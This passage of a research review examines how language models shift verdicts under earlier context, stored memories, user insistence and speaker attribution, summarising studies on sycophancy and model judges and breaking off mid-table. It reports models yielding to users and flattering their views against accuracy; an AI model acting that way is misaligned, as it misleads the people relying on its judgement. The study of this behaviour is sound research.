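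A history of earlier judgments shifted the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common verdict after such a history differed from the one it gave in a clean conversation. Random variation would rarely change the most common of ten answers, because repeated answers in clean conversations agreed about 97% of the time. Five earlier judgments had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about three times as large on items where the model was most uncertain as on items where it always gave the same answer.

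Earlier judgments evidently affected later verdicts, but the direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that earlier judgments, even evenly divided ones, push models toward "no". That conclusion needs checking, because Temkit defines a negative score as a move away from the answer that dominated the history, and the average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113. By that definition, the models answered "no" less often. In a separate test on code reviews, both kinds of history made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B more likely to answer "yes".

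Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item. This removes the bias by definition, since the study measures bias as a departure from the answer in a fresh context. The prompts contained no user opinion, no argument about the item and no new standard. A model can therefore change its verdict without deferring to a user or being given a reason to reconsider, then return to its first verdict in a fresh context.

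### When the new session is not empty

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now retain information about a user between sessions. In the simplest design *PersistBench* describes (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the software stores short statements about the user and inserts all of them before each new question. If *m* is this stored text, the model draws from p(*y* | *x*, *m*) in the new session instead of p(*y* | *x*). In the ventilator case, *m* might include "The user believes hospitals should save the most lives", and the model might answer "yes" the next day even though the user has not mentioned that view again.

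In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how often models switched to a user's side on 200 short moral dilemmas. In a simulated conversation, a user expressed a norm that would justify the worse action. The researchers then asked the model about the dilemma with no context, with the whole conversation, or with only what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted switches only on dilemmas that the model had answered correctly without context. GPT-5.2 switched 1.0% of the time when asked again without context, 5.7% with the whole conversation and 41.2% with memories from the system Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0.

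A few stored words can influence a verdict far more than the conversation they came from. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 memories per moral conversation, about 47 tokens in all. It mostly extracted what the user had said and left out the assistant's objections. With the whole conversation in its context, a model has those objections too and can continue the position it took before. Bensal and colleagues tested this by varying the simulated conversations, apparently with GPT-5.2 again.

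| Earlier conversation | Whole conversation in context | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supported the user's view | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant objected and the user held firm | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant objected and the user gave way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The assistant's objections made almost no difference with Mem0, but a retraction by the user made a large one with all three systems. When the researchers replaced Mem0's extracted memories with a prose summary that recorded both speakers, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, so lost context explains much of the effect. Presentation also matters, because the full text of the conversation changed more verdicts when the prompt presented it as stored memories (21.4%) than when it came with a minimal prompt (12.6%).

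These dilemmas came from a dataset that excludes controversial norms, so Bensal and colleagues could treat one answer as correct. On a contested claim, a model's leaning may be weaker and easier for a memory to change, but nobody could score the change as an error. In some of the switches, the model may also have taken the stored memory as an invitation to answer by the user's own standard. The question did not ask for that, and a user who has forgotten the earlier conversation could not know that the answer depended on it.

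Stored beliefs also affect factual answers. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired neutral factual questions with a mistaken memory, such as a user's recollection of being taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. The share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers that matched the mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on their sycophancy questions was about 97%, and the lowest, for GPT-5.2, was 59%. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic, so these figures don't estimate how often memory distorts ordinary answers. Under this rule, a model that failed in 60% of individual replies would fail 94% of the time if the replies were independent. Switching memory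 off substantially reduced the failures, so the memories caused many of them.

Filtering memories partly restores the reset. When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories that closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failure to use a memory the question required rose from 20% to 97%.

### Real users and personalised chatbots

Simulated users state their views more neatly than real ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They then gave models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

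A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised this share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The conversations themselves raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points in the same models. Neither changed it significantly for GPT-5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised it by 25 points, while the profile did not change it significantly.

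Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profiles, may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Some of the effect did not depend on the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised the share by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. On political topics, participants judged that explanations moved closer to their own views only when the model could infer those views from the earlier conversations.

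In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues studied personalisation in live debates. They assigned each of 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated GPT-4o, which was told to take the side they opposed, while a control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view. In some debates, the model also received the participant's background, opinions and written argument. The model's stance shifted by 1.19 points on a five-point scale without this information and by 1.48 with it. Participants' stances shifted by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively, not significantly more than the 0.75 points in the control group.

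The chatbots changed more than the people did, but GPT-4o began with an assigned stance, so its movement toward the middle may mean that it stopped playing a role rather than abandoned its own verdict. The evidence that personalisation increased the movement is weak. The published means and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.17 for the 0.29-point difference between the chatbots, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

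### Long-running agents and new versions

An agent that works on a task for hours or days may stay in a single session. Everything it reads and writes can remain in its context and affect later judgments. In the reading experiments by Geng and colleagues, longer and more coherent reading shifted models' positions more. An agent that researches a policy and then decides on it may therefore judge it differently than a fresh copy of the same model would. Its operator can check by asking a fresh copy the same question with a short, neutral statement of the facts.

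A verdict can also change between sessions because the company changed the model. A new version has different weights, so the probability of each verdict changes even when the context is empty. Without any context, GPT-4.1 Mini cleared the user in 73% of replies to Jain and colleagues' dilemmas, and GPT-5.1 did so in 41%. These are separate models, not versions of one, but a user whose app switched from the first to the second could get a different verdict in reply to the same message.

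Users and researchers may not notice such a change. Developers often request a model by a general name that the company can point to a newer version, and Temkit warns that repeating the experiment under the same names might unknowingly test different models. Using a dated version does not fully prevent the problem, since Himmelreich's trolley results changed within nine days under the same dated version. A researcher testing whether a model gives the same verdict again should switch memory off, record the exact version, and run the original and new sessions close together.

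## Sycophancy and the conditions under which models yield

Users often disagree with a model without offering an argument, and the model may still change its answer. Most research on this kind of sycophancy uses questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the model was right before the user objected. Contested claims have no agreed answer, so only some of the findings apply to them.

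### Agreement, politeness and error

Suppose a user says that the hospital may move the ventilator, and the model agrees. Its agreement is sycophantic only if the user's opinion influenced the answer more than it should have. One sign would be that the model also agrees with a user who has the opposite opinion and equally good reasons. A model that calls the user's view thoughtful but still disagrees is only being polite. A model that misstates a patient's chance of survival before the user has expressed any view has made an ordinary error.

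*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns part of this idea into a formal test. Let *Q* be a question, *C* the evidence supplied with it and *P*ⱼ an assertion of authority at strength *j*. A model whose answers follow the distribution π is pressure-independent if, for every *j*,

π(· | *P*ⱼ, *C*, *Q*) = π(· | ∅, *C*, *Q*)

The paper requires that adding the user's assertion not change the probability of any answer. This is a little too strict, since an expert's opinion is often some evidence. The paper also requires models to respond to the evidence in *C*, and it calls a model sycophantic if it fails either requirement. That definition is too broad, because it includes models that ignore both the user and the evidence, which are stubborn rather than sycophantic.

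A researcher testing for sycophancy needs to get the model's own answer before stating the user's view. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) points out that if the opening message already states the user's view, there is no earlier judgement to compare with, so the researcher cannot easily tell deference from moral uncertainty.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" for other behaviours, including flattery and comforting omissions. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% of the researchers considered sycophancy a significant problem, their individual ratings agreed poorly (an intraclass correlation of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). They gave the highest rating to dropping a correct answer after pushback. A model's ranking can depend on which behaviour is measured.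 SycEval, which tests rebuttals to factual answers, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it included, while ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice, ranked Gemini the least.

### From preference training to uncertainty

According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Perez and colleagues noticed in 2022 that language models tended to repeat a user's preferred answers. Sharma and colleagues traced this tendency to preference data in 2023. In preference training, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the second model learns that preference, and training pushes the chatbot toward agreement. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of researchers agreed that such training is the primary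 cause.

Sycophancy became widely known as a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported less sycophancy in newer models, but it has not disappeared. In Anthropic's data on real conversations, cited by Ye and colleagues, Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not.

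Later researchers questioned whether preference training explains all yielding. A model that is unsure of its answer may treat a confident user as a source of information, much as people do. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from a trained habit of agreeing. They first asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times, and called a model certain of its answer if it always chose the same option. They then offered the model a new, wrong option and asked it to keep its answer or switch.

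Models usually switched more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched in 5.5% of cases when it was certain and 21.9% when it was not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. But models were certain about most questions, so removing the uncertain cases changed the overall rates only slightly. On medical diagnosis, the average switch rate was 31.3% over all questions and 29.0% when the models were certain.

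Guo and colleagues call certain models' switches "pure sycophancy". That label is too strong for their main experiment, because the prompt only told models to consider an alternative option and re-evaluate the question, without claiming that the alternative was right. Some models may have inferred from the request that their first answer was wrong.

### Three rounds of insistence

The broadest test on recent models is by Yang and colleagues, who ran it in September 2026 on 200 questions, 50 each on common facts, reasoning problems, open questions and mental health. A scripted user first asked each question without expressing a view, then pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided stance for three turns. The pushes grew more direct, ending with a plea to say plainly that the user's answer was right.

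Each question came with 13 kinds of pressure. One was plain repetition. The other 12 added a sentence before the same words. Eight of these sentences were fallacies, such as a claim that everyone agrees, and four expressed emotion. Eight models answered with reasoning switched off, and two of them answered again with maximum reasoning. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded all 103,939 replies, and the analysis used only those on which they agreed. Three human raters checked 120 of those replies, and their majority verdict agreed with the models' grade on 118.

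The main measure, adoption, counts conversations in which the model endorsed the user's answer in its last reply but not in its first.

| Kind of question (reasoning off) | Adoption | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked facts | 1.3% | 0.0% and 3.6% |
| Puzzles in which one clue refutes the user | 6.4% | 0.0% and 20.0% |
| Puzzles that require combining several clues | 29.7% | 10.5% and 57.8% |
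| Quantities nobody knows | 8.0% | 0.0% and 35.6% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% | 0.4% and 51.4% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% | 38.6% and 99.5% |

In a statistical model of these results, the kind of question mattered most. The full model scored 0.523 on a measure of fit. Removing the kind of question lowered that score by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the choice of language model and 0.009 for the kind of pressure.

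### Checking an answer and solving a problem

The puzzles show why models yield more on some questions than on others. In one, three people live in three houses, and a clue says that the Swede's colour is white. If the user insists that it is red, the model needs only that clue to see the mistake. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model has to combine four clues to rule it out. Yang and colleagues define the verification cost of a claim *a* in a puzzle with clues *C* as

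min{ |*S*| : *S* ⊆ *C*, and no arrangement satisfies both *S* and *a* }

or the smallest number of clues that together exclude the claim. Each puzzle came with both an easy and a hard question, so the clues were the same and only the cost of checking differed. Adoption rose from 6.4% when one clue was enough to 48.0% when the model needed 12 or 16.

Systems of equations make it possible to separate checking from solving. A system with eight unknowns takes a lot of work to solve, but substituting a wrong solution into one equation will usually show that it's wrong. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems at the first attempt, yet it accepted the user's wrong solution at the end of only 1.2% of conversations. It accepted the solution at some point in 27.6%, so it often gave in and then recovered. Being able to check an answer evidently helps a model resist a wrong one even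 when it can't find the right one.

A model that yields may be abandoning an answer it can reach, or it may be following the user on a problem it can't solve. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues checked how the model first answered the same question in the other 12 conversations, before any pressure. On the harder puzzles, models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about questions they usually answered correctly and 35.5% of those about questions they usually got wrong. On the questions they usually got wrong, they yielded about as often (38.6%) even when their first answer happened to be right.

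With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all the harder puzzles it completed and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%. Neither model adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning problem. Without reasoning, Claude had adopted wrong answers in 19.2% of conversations about the harder puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%. Claude's improvement looks larger than it was because Claude ran out of space on some of the largest problems. In conversations completed under both settings, Claude's rate of adopting wrong answers fell by 7.8 percentage points.

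### Why the user's rhetoric made little difference

Models adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, compared with an average of 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Individual tactics ranged from 9.1% for a false dilemma ("agree or you don't care about helping me") to 17.4% for a claim that everyone agrees. Of the final adoptions, 84.0% first appeared in the reply to the user's first push, so a model that resisted once usually kept resisting.

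These results show that adding a bad argument to a demand has little further effect, whereas the new considerations in Tennant and colleagues' experiment did move verdicts. None of the 13 conditions contained a good argument, so the results don't show that models ignore the quality of arguments.

Other studies found larger effects from authority. Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched more often when the prompt said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists favoured the new option. The results may differ because users in the test by Yang and colleagues claimed to be experts themselves, and a stranger's claim of twenty years of study is weak evidence for a plainly wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also compared these claims with a prompt that already repeated the user's view, so the appeal to authority added less than it did in the study by Guo and colleagues,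 where the neutral prompt left that view out.

The length of the conversation matters too. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process images as well as text. Authority worked better than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure worked better over several. Four turns may be too few to show how far models can move. *SPINE* (2026) measured yielding every five turns and found that it kept increasing in every model. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 yielded least.

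### Policies, moral scenarios and personal choices

The policy questions covered abortion, euthanasia, guns, immigration and online speech, with four on each. The user pushed a conventionally progressive position on half and a conservative one on the other half. In one conversation, the user asked "What's your view on abortion policy?" and then insisted that abortion should be legal in essentially all circumstances.

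| Model (September 2026, reasoning off) | Contested policies | Personal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 99.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.6% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 8.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.4% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.4% | 97.9% |

DeepSeek accounts for nearly half of all adoptions on policy questions, and without it the overall rate would fall from 13.1% to about 8%. Gemini almost never endorsed a user's policy but nearly always endorsed a user's personal choice, which fits the explanation that neutrality training protects against sycophancy only on the topics it covers.

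In some cases where a model adopts a user's position, it may not have changed its verdict. A model that leans toward legal abortion may first give a neutral summary, then state its existing view when the user demands a plain answer. Pushing the model toward each side of the same question would help distinguish this from yielding. If it adopts both positions, it must have yielded at least once, since it can't have leaned both ways.

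Some of the recorded adoptions may be verdicts that hold only within a particular framework. The grading rules counted a reply as adoption if it affirmed the user's position without mentioning an opposing one, even if it included the words "within your framework" or "if one prioritizes X". For example, if a user argued that euthanasia should be legal and the model replied only that this follows if one gives priority to autonomy, the judges would record that the model had endorsed legalisation.

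The 13.1% figure is also weak evidence of how models respond to users who argue well. In the Brazilian experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, most models mirrored such users far more often.

The evidence on moral questions is much more limited. The test included only five moral scenarios, in which users asked whether they had behaved badly and then insisted that their conduct was justified. In one, the user felt no obligation to return in person to help a former employer. The eight models should have produced 520 such conversations, but only 156 entered the main analysis. In the rest, the model had already sided with the user or the two judges disagreed. Yang and colleagues give no separate rate for these scenarios.

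The personal choices are a poor substitute. Some had real stakes, such as whether to mute a draining friend for a week or tell them directly, but many were as minor as choosing between a warm bath and a slow walk in the evening. If the user keeps saying they want the bath, that is a good reason to recommend it, so a model that does so need not be sycophantic. We therefore can't tell from these results how often a model would yield on something like the ventilator case, which is neither a standard political controversy nor a matter of taste.

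### The same argument as a reply or side by side

To isolate the effect of the conversation, Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept the argument fixed and changed how the model encountered it. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. They then gave each model the other's full reasoning, either as a follow-up message challenging the model's answer or side by side with that answer, with a request to pick the more accurate one.

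The eight models chose the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% when they saw both answers together. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% and 56.5%) and smaller for GPT-4.1 (36.2% and 26.5%). GPT-4o mini chose the opposing answer less often when it came as a follow-up (37.6%) than when it saw both together (46.1%). Newer models have since superseded all eight.

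A model may yield to a follow-up argument because it defers to the user, or because that argument is the last thing it reads. The models that Tennant and colleagues tested leaned toward whichever reason appeared in the latest message, even when the user expressed no view. A follow-up that repeats both arguments in random order would help to separate these explanations.

Models also accepted formally worded challenges more often when these included reasoning (56.1% of the time) than when they gave only an answer (24.1%). Yet "The answer should be C", which gave no reasoning, succeeded 84.5% of the time. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual assertiveness. The wording of the request may also have contributed, since the formal version included an instruction to consider the model's own earlier analysis before choosing, while the casual one sounds like a correction from somebody who knows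 the answer.

Because these questions had correct answers, Kim and Khashabi could also measure whether switching helped. They subtracted how often models abandoned correct answers from how often they abandoned wrong ones. The difference was 24.6 points for side-by-side comparison, 21.1 for a follow-up with full reasoning and 17.1 for "The answer should be C". The most persuasive message therefore had one of the smallest differences.

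### Judges that reverse their decisions

Developers often use one model to judge which of two replies is better. These judgements resemble contested claims more than multiple-choice questions do, because good replies can differ in several ways and people disagree about which matter most. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how easily a judge changes its decision. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 pairs of replies at temperature 0, then challenged each decision by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or offering reasons for the other reply.

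Repeating the prompt changed only 2 of the judges' 200 decisions, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Challenges in favour of the other reply reversed 49% of decisions, and citing experts reversed 74%. Where people had also rated the replies, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference.

Dutta and Moharir ran a second version of the experiment to test whether a user can steer these judges toward either reply. The challenge named one of the two replies regardless of which the judge had chosen, so it often supported the judge's own decision. The judges changed 19.4% of their decisions, but they did not move toward the named reply. They chose it 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after a neutral request.

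If the neutral request again changed nothing, these figures imply that the judges reversed about 21% of the decisions that the challenge supported and about 18% of those that it opposed. They seem to have treated any challenge as a sign of a mistake, largely regardless of which reply it favoured. That makes them unreliable, but not sycophantic in the sense of moving toward the user's view.

However, the 49% came entirely from challenges that opposed the judge's decision, and the comparable figure in the second version is only about 18%. Something besides the choice of target must have differed, perhaps the wording or the sample, so the 49% may not hold for other challenges.

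### Judging a statement or a speaker

A model's verdict can also change when the text attributes a claim to a speaker, even one who is not the user. In *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025), five small models judged both whether statements answering factual questions were correct and whether a speaker who gave the same answers in a short dialogue was correct. GPT-4o mini accepted more true answers when they came from a speaker (75.1%, against 60.2%), but it rejected fewer false ones (67.3%, against 80.3%). Llama 3.1 8B was instead slightly more critical when judging speakers.

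*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) extended this to nine sets of questions and 280 real conversations from r/AmIOverreacting, a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting in a quarrel. It measures the shift with a score:

DDS = (change in accuracy on correct claims) − (change in accuracy on incorrect claims)

Suppose a model correctly judges 60% of true statements and 80% of false ones. When a speaker makes the same claims, it correctly judges 75% of the true ones and 65% of the false ones. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but its DDS is 15 − (−15) = 30, because it agrees more often with speakers whether they are right or wrong. GPT-4o's score was −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on the quarrels. All four models scored highest on the quarrels, and Gemma 3 12B reached about +86.

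For the quarrels, the researchers derived the correct verdict by assuming that if the forum cleared one party, the other was overreacting. That assumption is doubtful, since both may have behaved reasonably, but the score doesn't depend on which claims are labelled correct. With yes-or-no answers, the score equals the rise in "yes" answers on correct claims plus the rise on incorrect ones, so swapping the labels doesn't change it. GPT-4o's score of +58 means it agreed with a judgement about 29 percentage points more often, on average, when one of the people involved had expressed it.

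Some of the shift on the other question sets may come from a difference in meaning. In one statement, "the correct answer" to how to help a friend whose private details have been published online is to block and ignore the culprit. A speaker who gives that advice hasn't claimed that it is the only correct answer, so a reader could reasonably accept the advice but reject the statement. The quarrels don't have this problem because the judgement is worded the same in both versions.

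No user took a side in these experiments, so the models were not agreeing with the person asking. They may have learned a more general tendency to avoid contradicting people. In a test on GPT-4o mini, labelling the second speaker "LLM" instead of "User" lowered the score by 17.7 points.

### From checkable to contested claims

The effect of verification difficulty has no direct counterpart for an evaluative claim, because no set of clues would refute the view that doctors should not withdraw care they have begun. Extended reasoning could help a model resist a false prediction about how many lives a policy would save, but it can't settle how much those lives should count against a commitment to the first patient. The results on personal choices suggest that the effect of extended reasoning will vary by model. Maximum reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 5's adoption rate from 44.2% to 25.2%, while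 GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed near 90%.

The distinction between abandoning a known answer and deferring on an unsolved problem also needs adapting for contested questions, because a researcher can't say that a model has solved one. A researcher can still measure how consistently the model answers in fresh sessions, as Guo and colleagues did. Models should yield more often when their verdicts are less settled, just as those verdicts flip more often after rewording, and the study of model judges supports this. Challenges reversed 75% of decisions on pairs about which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had initially disagreed and 43% on the others, although the first group had only 17 pairs. Deference is harder to justify on evaluative questions, because a user's confidence is much weaker evidence about what a hospital ought to do than about a fact such as the name of a capital city.

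A model's resistance to pressure on checkable questions is a poor guide to its resistance on contested ones. Resistance varies even among questions with no answer key, as the gap between Gemini's rates on policies and personal choices shows. Training on particular topics may matter more. *SPINE* found that models held out longer against unethical requests than against false factual claims, and attributes this to training that penalises endorsing stereotypes. It argues that no comparable training teaches a model to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

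Comparisons between formats are the easiest to apply to contested claims because they don't require a known correct answer. A researcher could present the same argument about ventilators both as a user's reply and alongside the model's own reasoning, or ask about a moral judgement with and without attributing it to a speaker. *SWAY* (2026) made a similar comparison using moral judgements, preferences and debate topics, and found that six models leaned toward whichever answer the wording presupposed. Telling the models not to be sycophantic sometimes strengthened this tendency. Prompting them to reason through a counterfactual removed nearly all of it in most cases.

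## How to tell deference from warranted revision

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on most tests of sycophancy but would be a bad adviser. To judge a revision, a researcher needs some idea of how far the model should have moved. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the model shifted toward it, and the reply became epistemically worse as a result. Flip rates measure only whether the model shifted toward the cue. Contested claims have no answer key, so researchers need some other standard for judging whether the reply got worse.

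### How far an argument should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, is the obvious candidate. In its odds form, for a claim *H* and evidence *E*, it is

P(*H* | *E*) / P(¬*H* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | ¬*H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(¬*H*)]

The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

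Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.30 to the forecast that reallocating ventilators would save lives over a whole pandemic. Its odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A user then presents an argument, and the model would be three times as likely to encounter one this good if the forecast were true as if it were false. Multiplying the odds by three gives about 1.29, a credence of 0.56.

If the model instead moves to 0.90, its odds are 9, which is 21 times what they were. The argument accounts for a factor of 3 and leaves a factor of 7 unexplained. A researcher can look for the source of that factor by presenting the same argument in an unsigned document. If the model still moves to 0.90, it overreacts to arguments, which is a fault but not deference. If it moves to 0.56 and reaches 0.90 only when the user endorses the argument, the endorsement causes the extra movement, which is deference.

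The user's opinion is also evidence, but it would justify a factor of 7 only if users like this one endorsed the forecast seven times as often when it is true as when it is false. A stranger with an opinion about pandemics is not that reliable, though an intensive care specialist might conceivably be.

### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, built a test on this idea. They ask a model how probable a claim *X* is, how probable some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true, and how probable it would be if *X* were false. From these answers they calculate what the model ought to believe after learning *E*:

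P\*(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*E* | ¬*X*) (1 − P(*X*))]

They then ask the model directly for the probability of *X* given *E*, in three versions. In the neutral version, they ask the model to suppose that *E* happens. In the third-party version, a named person believes *X* because of *E*, and in the user version, "I" believe it for the same reason.

The descriptive measure is the change in log odds from one version to another. For the step from the third party to the user, it is

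log[*p*ᵤ / (1 − *p*ᵤ)] − log[*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)]

where *p*ᵤ and *p*ₜ are the model's answers in the user and third-party versions. A model that answered 0.56 for the third party and 0.90 for the user would score log 7, or about 1.95. The normative measure is the change in the model's average distance from P\* (technically, the root mean square error) when somebody's opinion is added. Neither measure requires anyone to know whether *X* is true.

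The test covers three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, with the country as the evidence. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the first two. In one moral case, Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, and the evidence is that she supports three children and cannot take more days off work.

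All six models shifted more when the user held the view than when a third party did. If the logarithms are natural, the average extra shift would raise a probability of 50% to about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and 76% in Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-4o mini, the shift from the neutral version was about four fifths as large when the third party held the view as when the user did.

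Only the speaker changes between the third-party and user versions, so the comparison between them is clean. Some of the extra shift might still be reasonable, since a user may know more about the situation than someone identified only by a first name. The step from the neutral version is harder to interpret because there the model is told to suppose that *E* happens, whereas in the other versions *E* is only somebody's reason for a belief.

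The normative results are weaker. Before the prompt included anyone's opinion, the models' answers already missed P\* by 0.20 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.45 (Mistral 7B). Adding the user's belief changed this error by at most 0.06, and in two of the six models it reduced the error. Atwell and colleagues explain that an opinion increases the error when the model has already updated too much, but can accidentally push a model that has updated too little toward the right answer. The first effect is arithmetic, since raising an answer that is already too high must increase its error, but the second means that sycophancy can make a model look more rational.

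Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to be more consistent. In BayesSFT, they fine-tuned it on the 600 answers that came closest to Bayes' rule, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. In BayesDPO, they showed it pairs of candidate answers and rewarded the one closer to P\*. The extra shift toward the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO. But BayesSFT made the model treat users and third parties more equally partly by raising the shift toward third parties from about zero to 0.66.

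### The same false claim from different sources

GPT-4o mini's results suggest that some apparent deference to users is a response to any opinion in the context. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that Llama 3.3 70B rated most probable, so that it would be tempting. They kept the option the same and varied whether the sentence attributed it to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

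Models sometimes changed their answers in response to every kind of source. They did so far more often for credible sources than for the user, and somewhat more often for the user than for an unnamed friend. They also followed a source more often as the share of its previous answers described as correct rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This is roughly what we would expect if models treat claims as evidence. But the user's small advantage over the friend looks like deference, since neither has any stated expertise.

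A model might still agree with the user because the user will read the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in another that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both. The models had not simply ignored the instructions. Shapira and colleagues checked that the models understood who would see the answer, using comprehension questions and a separate control task in which one option earned points only if the user received the response.

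This is good evidence against the idea that models calculate what will please their reader, but weaker evidence against sycophancy in general. If preference training has taught a model to favour whatever answer a user states, that habit may persist even when the prompt says the user has left.

### When a less sycophantic model is only harder to move

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source endorse the right option. These questions made up half the set. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

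Opus followed a credible source on only 27% of all questions, so it can have accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions, even if it rejected every false one. Sonnet followed credible sources 98% of the time on average, so it accepted at least 96% of their false suggestions. Opus therefore looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but neither model seems to have separated correct suggestions from false ones very well. Still, a model that can't check an answer has some reason to trust a textbook.

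Opus may simply have been more confident in its first answers, so that any contradiction would move it less. Shapira and colleagues addressed this by keeping the model fixed and changing its instructions. They told models to be less agreeable toward the user and did not mention other sources. The models then adopted the user's answers less often, and they also adopted answers from credible sources less often. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 across the four frontier models.

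To find out why, they looked for the parts of a model that produce deference. This requires access to the weights, so they used two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model gave in to a user without good reason. For every eligible weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of those responses, using

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

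where ℓ is the model's loss on the response, a number that is larger when the response is less probable. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. That is about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama's rate of yielding fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Scores on most general tests stayed close to the originals, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed little. But responses to credible sources also weakened, although none of the examples used to choose the weights involved a credible source. The table gives the average shift in log odds toward the asserted answer.

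| Assertion | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after pruning | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
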